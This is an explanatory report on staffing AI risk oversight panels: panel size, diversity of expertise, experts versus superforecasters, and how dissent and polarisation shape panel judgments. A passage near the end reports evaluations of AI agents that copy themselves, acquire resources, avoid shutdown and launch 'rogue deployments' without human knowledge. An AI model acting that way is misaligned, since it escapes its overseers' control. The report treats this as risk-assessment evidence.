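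| EPPI-Centre | Committees in several fields | Review of earlier reviews | Diminishing returns above 12 |

Revenue forecasting is the closest match to the cyberattack question. In both cases, people with different knowledge and loyalties have to use incomplete evidence to estimate something that hasn't happened yet. The main difference is that revenue forecasters learn every year how far off they were and can use decades of earlier figures, while an AI panel can do neither. If coordination problems make a varied commission of nine less accurate despite these advantages, they are probably at least as severe on a varied AI panel, though independent experts may cooperate more easily than political appointees.

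Juries also resemble AI panels in that they judge a single case on disputed evidence selected by other people, and may never find out whether they were right. But jurors are amateurs who all hear the same testimony, while an AI panel has specialists who know different things, so an extra member could bring new information as well as another reading of the same evidence. Clinical guideline groups also mix specialists and are probably the nearest match in membership, but the figure of twelve that comes from them concerns whether groups agree, not whether they are right.

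The other tasks are less informative. People who break a letter code know when they have succeeded, and central bankers see new inflation figures every month. A company board mostly supervises managers, and its success depends on a market it doesn't control.

Many of the results fall between five and twelve members partly because researchers chose to study groups of about that size, so they are not independent confirmations of the same answer. Experiments that compared groups of four and eight, or juries of six and twelve, could not show whether a group of 20 or 25 would have done better or worse. Tausczik and Huang did test groups of up to 32, but only on a web forum.

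The UN panel has 40 members, more than four times as many as most of the largest revenue commissions. These studies are therefore better evidence about how many people should draft one chapter of the panel's report than about how many the General Assembly should appoint.

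## Which mix of expertise judges AI risk best?

The usual advice for choosing a government panel is to appoint people who differ from one another. Some simple algebra supports this advice, but people often draw conclusions that don't follow from the algebra.

### When a different opinion helps

Suppose three panel members forecast how often the cyberattack model will succeed in day-long runs, before anyone has tested it properly. The developer then tests it, and it succeeds in 30% of runs.

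| Member | Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from the panel's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation specialist | 12% | 18² = 324 | 14² = 196 |
| Penetration tester | 24% | 6² = 36 | 2² = 4 |
| Head of IT | 42% | 12² = 144 | 16² = 256 |
| Average | 26% | 168 | 152 |

The panel's average forecast is 26%, which is 4 points off and closer than any of the three members. Its squared error is 4² = 16, which is also 168 − 152. This is no coincidence. For any set of forecasts,

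squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts.

When a panel's forecast is the average of its members' forecasts, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Scott Page, an American social scientist, calls this the diversity prediction theorem. The variance is the average squared distance between the members' forecasts and the panel's forecast. Because it can't be negative, the panel's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, although it can be larger than the best member's.

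Adding variety to a panel can make its forecast worse. Suppose a fourth member joins and forecasts 90%. The variance rises from 152 to 882, but the average squared error rises more, from 168 to 1,026. The panel's average is now 42%, which is 12 points off instead of 4.

If he had said 55%, he would still have been the least accurate of the four, with an error of 25 points, but the average would have moved to 33.25%, slightly closer to the truth than before. Any forecast between 26% and 58% would have helped, because the first three members were too low on average and he would have raised the average without overshooting the truth by as much as they had undershot it. A mediocre forecaster who errs in the opposite direction from his colleagues can therefore improve the group's average more than a good one who errs in the same direction.

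Nobody making appointments knows which way the panel will err, so their best option is to look for candidates who use different evidence or reason differently, which makes the members' errors less correlated. Appointing someone because they disagree with everyone else is a much worse strategy, since that person may simply be wrong.

### Can variety beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated a ring of 2,000 spots, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and had artificial problem-solvers search it for high values. Each solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with steps of 3, 7 and 11 checked the spot three ahead and moved there if its value was higher, then tried seven, then eleven, and stopped when none of the three steps led to a higher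 value. In a group, the next solver started where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended when no member could improve on the current spot.

In Hong and Page's comparison, a group of ten randomly chosen solvers reached an average value of about 94.5, while a group of the ten best individual solvers reached about 92.6. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. A random group usually had a member who could find a better solution from there.

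They also proved that a large enough random group will almost certainly outperform a group of top performers if both come from a very large pool. The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck short of the best solution, but that some kind of solver can improve on any inferior solution. A large enough random group will almost certainly contain every kind of solver, so it never gets stuck. If the pool is large enough, the top performers will all be copies of the single best kind, so they all get stuck in the same places.

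The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed that the theorem as stated was missing an assumption, and argued that the corrected version is close to trivial because the "best" group amounts to one solver repeated many times. She also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity, and that computer scientists already knew about those benefits.

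Daniel Singer defended the simulation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), showing that groups chosen deliberately for their variety also do well. But in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the kind of problem. On Hong and Page's ring, the value of one spot does not help predict the values of its neighbours, so a solver's success on one ring does not carry over to the next. When Grim and colleagues made the values less random, ability did carry over, and groups of the best performers could win.

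Thompson seems right about the theorem, and Singer about the simulation. For an AI panel, though, the biggest problem is Hong and Page's assumption that solvers recognise a better solution when they see it, which neither dispute was mainly about. People breaking a letter code can do this, but the members of an AI panel usually can't.

The warning about choosing members who are nearly alike does still apply. Ten leading specialists in model evaluation may have read the same papers and worked at the same few organisations, so the tenth would probably add less than a competent person who knows how hospitals recover from attacks.

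### Different knowledge, different backgrounds

A team can be diverse in what its members know or in their age, sex, ethnicity and nationality. Researchers have examined hundreds of times how both kinds of diversity relate to the performance of work teams. *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (Horwitz and Horwitz, 2007) combined 35 studies and found that teams with more varied expertise and training performed somewhat better, while demographic variety made no reliable difference.

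Other early reviews found that demographically varied teams performed slightly worse. Van Dijk, van Engen and van Knippenberg (2012) re-examined this in *Defying conventional wisdom*, using 146 studies. The disadvantage appeared when people such as team leaders rated the team's performance, but not in more objective measures, so some of it probably reflected the raters' perceptions rather than the team's actual performance.

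The largest review is *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* by Wallrich and colleagues (2024), which covers 615 reports. On average, teams that varied more in demographics, job-related background or ways of thinking performed better, but every correlation was below 0.1. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the more varied of two randomly chosen teams would perform better only about 53% of the time. The correlations were somewhat higher for complex and creative tasks, which is mildly encouraging for AI oversight panels.

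These averages come from ordinary teams, where differences in background may be irrelevant to the work. A correlation across hundreds of sales and engineering teams can't show how much an AI panel with nobody who understands cyberattacks would gain by appointing someone who does. There are also reasons other than accuracy to want demographic and regional variety. The UN panel advises 193 governments, and many of them would ignore a report by 40 Americans and Europeans even if it were excellent.

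### Experts against superforecasters

The most direct evidence about who judges AI risk well comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. For about four months they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. They could earn money for doing this well.

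All accounts put the number of participants at 169. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts reverse the two numbers, but the difference is too small to affect the results. It matters more that the experts were not a typical sample of their fields. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

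By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

The two groups were further apart on AI, and both were wrong in the same direction. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results of four tests of AI systems.

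| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. But the four rows are closer to one result than to four independent ones, because they all depend largely on whether language models would improve faster than people expected.

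The experts' lead on AI is also less impressive because they did worse than the superforecasters on the climate questions. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which led to smaller errors on AI and larger ones on climate technology. Perhaps people who devote their careers to a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and AI happened to progress fast enough to justify that optimism, though two fields are too few to be sure.

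Whether the institute combined the forecasts mattered far more than which group they came from. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. But the medians did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities. A panel on AI should probably still have someone draw the trend line before it starts debating.

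These results didn't settle who was right about the long-run danger. The median expert had put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster had put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and how dangerous they thought the future was. In a later project by the institute with 22 participants, concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and sceptics put it at 0.12%. A government can't choose between such estimates by checking who predicted test scores better.

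Months of contact also changed few minds. Some participants blamed the format, in which they exchanged written comments and often waited more than a week for a reply. One described his team as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" and thought that teams of three to five would have been more engaging. Putting experts and generalists in the same group evidently doesn't guarantee that they learn from each other.

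### A larger and newer panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and collects forecasts from its members every month. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy at launch. LEAP also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. It shows what different kinds of experts would bring to an oversight body, although it is a survey and its members don't write a joint text as such a body would.

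The panellists' professions made little difference to their forecasts. The institute compared each pair of professions on each suitable question, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. Economists and industry people on this panel mostly expected the same future, despite economists' reputation for being sceptical about AI and industry people's for being enthusiastic.

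Individual experts disagreed a great deal, however. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous open question in mathematics, while another quarter gave at most 30%. A panel with one economist, one computer scientist and one policy specialist could therefore look balanced while all three held the same opinion, so an appointing body that wants a range of views has to ask candidates what they think.

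The heads of AI companies differed from the panel much more than the panel's own industry members did. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median expert on the panel expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030. Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Chief executives may choose public statements like these for effect, whereas LEAP's members answer precisely worded questions.

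Company leaders have nevertheless forecast the speed of progress rather well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had also underestimated progress, suggests that someone who read a leader's "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well. This is one writer's scoring of a period in which AI advanced quickly, and the same leaders would have been badly wrong in a slower one. But if most of a panel underestimates the speed of progress and company insiders overestimate it, averaging their forecasts should help, just as the member who said 55% helped the panel in the first example.

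### How LEAP's forecasts have held up

Most of LEAP's questions are about 2030 or later, but results have already exceeded several of its forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems in total. The experts were too cautious, but on such a short test each additional problem raises the score by almost seven points.

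The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI solved one in 2026, which doesn't make the forecast wrong but was plainly sooner than the experts had expected. Top forecasters hadn't expected it either. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that as late as the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance of AI solving such a problem that year, and he counts this among their failures.

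The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers LEAP's eighth survey, from April and May 2026. Despite the title, the question members answered for a second time was about the size of AI's impact by 2040, not when some level of AI would arrive. They rated the impact on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. In nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. Most individuals changed their ratings very little.

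Members also forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen this century. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

Experts and superforecasters in the same survey also forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. In early May, before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that runs such tests, reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to what both groups had forecast for the end of December.

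The superforecasters no longer seem to be the slow group. The table combines answers from the eighth survey with one from the ninth, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability? (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Will an AI-driven event kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050? (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
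| Will AI's effect on the US over 20 years be positive? (share who say so) | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Experts and superforecasters have fairly similar expectations here, while the public expects slower AI progress, fewer disasters and less benefit than either group. Choosing between experts and superforecasters may matter less now than it did in 2022.

How a panel's questions are worded can matter as much as who answers them. The institute asked members to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario matched reality best. Its first report wrongly described the answer, 23%, as the chance experts gave to rapid AI progress by 2030. A member could be certain that 23% of her colleagues would choose that scenario and still think it had almost no chance of getting the most votes. The institute corrected the wording after readers noticed the error. In the 2022 project,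 members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. Experts are probably less sensitive to this, but nobody who discussed the result could say by how much.

### Should AI systems have a seat?

A panel can now also ask AI systems for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares their accuracy with that of superforecasters. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and similar sites, where people forecast one-off events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on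 the market questions, which tend to need more judgment.

AI reached parity, which is close to but not the same as beating the benchmark, sooner than forecasters expected. In a LEAP survey published that February, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert predicted by 2030.

The comparison is weakened because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024 and the AI systems answer different, newer questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for how hard each set is. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) raised this objection before the July results, and added that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, and its claim that humans were well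 ahead on market questions is out of date. Both objections are still reasonable, and the institute acknowledges the first.

A contest in which people and AI systems answer the same questions avoids the problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes one between ten professional forecasters and hundreds of AI bots. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a negligible margin, down from 20 points a year earlier. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points. Adding the 264 weaker bots to the best ten made the team much worse, which suggests that having many members may not make up for a panel's mediocre ones.

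AI forecasters are less proven on conditional questions, which are the ones a panel most needs to answer. The cyberattack panel, for example, wants to know how likely an attack is if it recommends an ordinary release, and how likely if it recommends a delay. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

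Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If panels delay mainly the most dangerous models, delayed models might cause more attacks than the others, even though delay prevents some attacks. A forecaster could then accurately predict that more attacks will follow a delay. The institute plans to study this with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

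AI systems have also underestimated AI progress, as people have. This is the kind of shared error that an extra forecaster doesn't correct.

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing regular forecasts of catastrophic risk made by AI models. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median forecast from four models was a 6% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. LEAP's experts had said 2% on a similar question. The models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and predictions like these have no track record, so the difference is not enough to conclude that the experts underestimate the risk.

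All four models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so their errors are likely to be correlated. A panel that relied on them would also be using two companies' products to judge how dangerous those companies' products are. AI forecasts are still cheap enough that a panel should consult them, though they would be more useful as a check on its members than as a replacement for any of them. The panel could request hundreds of forecasts under different assumptions and investigate those that differ most from its own.

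### Different tasks need different members

The cyberattack panel has to read technical evaluations, forecast what will happen, and decide how much risk is acceptable. There is no reason to expect the same people to be best at all three, yet much of the argument about who belongs on a panel treats "judging AI risk" as one skill.

An oversight body needs technical specialists to read AI evaluations. They would notice, for example, that the testers stopped each run after an hour, or that an impressive score comes from only 15 problems. A superforecaster with no background in AI might also notice these limitations, but would probably take longer. No study has measured which specialists read AI evaluations most accurately, so this judgment rests on common sense.

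Specialists can agree on a measurement and still disagree about what it implies. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. METR ran the study with the institute because people disagreed so much about the implications of tests of AI's research ability. A test measures what a model can do, but whether criminals will use the model to shut down a hospital next year also depends on the criminals, the hospital and what everyone else does in the meantime.

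For that forecast, the evidence favours a panel that combines separate estimates from experts and people with good forecasting records. The UN's published selection criteria don't include candidates' forecasting records. Adding a few proven forecasters would be an inexpensive experiment. They should work from explicit assumptions about the pace of AI progress, because these can matter more than who is forecasting. In LEAP's ninth survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

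Deciding what risk is acceptable is a value judgment. Members who agree on the probability of harm can still weigh a missed danger and a false alarm differently, and technical knowledge won't settle which of them is right, so a penetration tester's opinion deserves no more weight than a patient's. Experts may also have different values from the people they advise, or at least different expectations. On LEAP, experts and superforecasters were considerably more likely than the public to expect AI to do good overall, so a panel made up only of such people might accept risks that the public would refuse.

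The EU has already partly divided the work between its Scientific Panel and its Advisory Forum. If a single body does all of it, the members should at least answer each question separately. Otherwise, a member who thinks an attack would be terrible may say the chance is 40% when she believes it is 20%, because she wants a delay. Her colleagues would have a worse forecast, and they wouldn't know that she actually disagreed with them about values.

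## What happens when members hold opposed views or have a stake in the answer?

Governments sometimes put people who disagree on the same panel, hoping that argument will lead them to the truth. For AI risk, the best evidence comes from an experiment in which 22 people spent two months on the question and finished almost as far apart as they had started. Disagreement can still improve a panel, and its absence is a good reason to worry. Members who would gain or lose money from the panel's conclusion are a harder problem.

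### Two months of arguing about AI risk

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts and superforecasters barely influenced each other during a four-month forecasting tournament in 2022. Critics suggested that the two groups had hardly engaged with each other and that many experts didn't know the case for AI risk very well. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested these suggestions with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

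For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1% and had given good reasons. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

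Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

For eight weeks, participants debated on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. On the calls, they had to summarise each other's views before looking for evidence that might resolve their disagreement. Moderators ran about 35 of the calls. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous and could question experts from organisations such as DeepMind.

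| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of forecasts at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two groups' median forecasts moved slightly closer together, but probably not much of that change came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. That shift in attitudes would have happened without the project. Among the sceptics, one corrected a typo, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

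Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. At the end, participants wrote down the best arguments for both sides, and each side described the other's case much as its supporters did. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and require many unlikely steps. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants expected competition to make developers careless and thought nobody had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. However, some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

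The researchers chose people whose views were far apart, so the experiment can't show how quickly an ordinary panel with more moderate members would converge. Even so, the ranges of the two groups' forecasts nearly met by the end, when the most worried sceptic said 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group said 2.4%.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). They also gave similar chances that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years (30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

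They also disagreed about how to reason. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on most continents. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what prominent optimists and pessimists said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, also traces their disagreement mainly to differing forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and less to moral conflict. If that is right, asking a panel's members about probabilities and values separately will make their disagreement clearer but won't remove it.

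### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example of an ideal crux, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that explosive economic growth by 2030 would make extinction 90% likely, and that without such growth the risk is below 1%. They disagree only about the chance of such growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. By 2030 they will know whether it happened, and will then agree almost completely.

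If a panel's disagreement were like this, its members could write down the question and wait for the answer. The participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and studied four questions in more depth. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. They found nothing close to Alice and Bob's question.

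The best question they found was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down when operating "in the wild". It was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

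The pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use as typical has the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk of catastrophe, as forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

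If evaluators find the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than before, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake will hardly react. They will move closer only if evaluators find nothing. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22.2% chance that evaluators will find the abilities. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is only about one point smaller than today's. (The researchers' own figure, based on a logarithmic measure of disagreement, is a reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5%.)

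Blake is less responsive than most sceptics. The median sceptic would raise the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if evaluators found the abilities, but gave that only a 1% chance. Sceptics couldn't consistently have expected to move much more. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. So their small expected updates are not, by themselves, a sign of stubbornness.

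Each side thought it would learn most if people like its own members changed their minds. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If the researchers did, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. A panel that wants to settle a dispute by inviting an outside expert should first check that both sides would listen to that expert.

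Some popular topics were useless for this purpose. The median member of each group wouldn't have changed their forecast at all if they learned whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year, or whether the US government would require testing before release. These were quick forecasts by 22 people, so most of the detailed ranking is unreliable. But a panel could ask its members the same kind of question before discussing a topic at length, to check whether the answer would change anyone's mind.

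### The leading question in late 2026

The published evidence doesn't show the three abilities in the question, but it is much closer to showing them than it used to be. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models. The evaluators concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

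In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported that some models could copy themselves from start to finish in simplified tests. Self-copying therefore seems the closest of the three abilities, and avoiding shutdown the furthest away. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and the question stays open until the end of 2030. The median sceptic's estimate of 1% now looks far too low, and the concerned group's 25% may also be too low.

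A positive finding might not settle much, though. One sceptic pointed out that models could have all three abilities in a very weak form, or have them without using them to harm anyone. Two of the concerned participants said the finding would make them less worried, one because it would mean evaluators were good enough to catch the problem. A panel that wants evidence to settle an argument needs to agree beforehand on what each result would mean, or its members may start arguing about the result instead.

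### How dissent helps without producing agreement

Disagreement helped groups make the right choice in a hidden-profile experiment that Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Felix Brodbeck and colleagues published in 2006. They asked 135 three-person groups to choose between four job candidates. When all three members initially favoured the same wrong candidate, the group hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members initially disagreed did better, even if every member's first choice was wrong, and better still if one member already favoured the right candidate. A single dissenter helped as much as three members with three different favourites.

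Members who agree at the start can confirm their choice and stop there, but members who disagree have to give reasons, which brings out facts. Most of the benefit of disagreement came from more intensive discussion, and some came from a better balance between facts everyone already knew and facts only some members knew. The members actually held these opposing views and had not been assigned them by a chair.

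The experiment with Dutch board members is a reason for caution, because none of its seven groups with a three-way split found the best candidate. This could be bad luck, since if each group had a 20% chance of success, all seven would fail about 21% of the time. The groups also had only 15 minutes and had to agree unanimously, so some may have spent their time negotiating.

There was plenty of dissent between the sceptics and the concerned group, and they had far more than 15 minutes to talk, yet they didn't agree. In a hidden profile, people can identify the one answer the facts support by pooling what they know. The facts available in 2023 couldn't settle the risk of catastrophe by 2100 in that way, so the participants had to rely on general assumptions about the world, and they disagreed about those assumptions.

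In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the surveyed scholars who had taken part in such collaborations reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some in the last group said they now knew when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. The scholars were judging their own and their opponents' open-mindedness, so the 34% may be too high.

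People can use new evidence correctly and still end up further apart. Suppose the penetration tester on the cyberattack panel thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, and the head of IT thinks there is a 40% chance. Because they disagree, they go through the tests carefully and discover that the testers stopped every run after an hour. If everything they learn from this discussion is, taken together, three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless, each should triple their odds that it is dangerous. The penetration tester's estimate then rises to about 14% and the head of IT's to about 67%, so the gap between them grows from 35 to about 53 percentage points.

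| | Penetration tester | Head of IT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds before | 5 to 95 | 40 to 60 | – |
| Probability before | 5% | 40% | 35 points |
| Odds after | 15 to 95 | 120 to 60 | – |
| Probability after | 14% | 67% | 53 points |

Both members have learned the same thing and responded correctly, but their disagreement has grown from 35 points to 53. Anyone who judged the discussion by whether it brought them closer would call it a failure.

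However, they may now agree on what to do. Suppose a missed danger is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, so a delay is justified when the probability of danger is above 10%. Only the head of IT's estimate was above 10% before the discussion, and now both members' estimates are. Some of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration reasoned similarly. One said that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. A panel with opposed views should therefore ask whether its members can agree on a recommendation, even if they can't agree on the probability.

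### When everyone already agrees

A panel without dissent can become more extreme. In a 2005 experiment, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Each group came from a single Colorado city, either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. In private answers afterwards, the people from Boulder had mostly become more liberal and the people from Colorado Springs more conservative. Views within each group had also become more alike.

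When people who lean the same way discuss a question, their views tend to become more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. One explanation is that they mostly know arguments for their own side, so each member hears new reasons to go further and few reasons to stop. Another is that members want to seem at least as committed as everyone else. Both can happen among reasonable people, and a panel of experts who all thought that developers were exaggerating the dangers could polarise in the same way.

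American appeals courts provide better evidence about professionals, because their judges usually sit in panels of three, assigned more or less at random. Sunstein, Schkade and Lisa Ellman studied thousands of votes for *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (2004). In many areas of law, judges appointed by Republican presidents voted more conservatively, and those appointed by Democratic presidents more liberally, when the other two judges on the panel were appointed by presidents of the same party. Because the panels were assigned more or less at random, the colleagues probably caused the difference.

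On abortion and the death penalty, however, judges mostly voted the same way whoever they sat with, perhaps because their convictions were too strong. It is also unclear how much of the effect elsewhere came from judges changing their minds. A judge outnumbered two to one may go along with the majority to avoid the work and unpleasantness of writing a dissent, which would make mixed panels look more moderate even if nobody had persuaded anyone.

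The study also couldn't show which votes were correct. Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller came closer in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), which examined cases where established doctrine required judges to accept a government agency's interpretation of the law. When the doctrine went against the majority's political preferences, the majority followed it almost twice as often if the third judge came from the other party. Cross and Tiller argue that the third judge can act as a whistleblower, because a dissenting opinion would expose the majority's departure from the doctrine.

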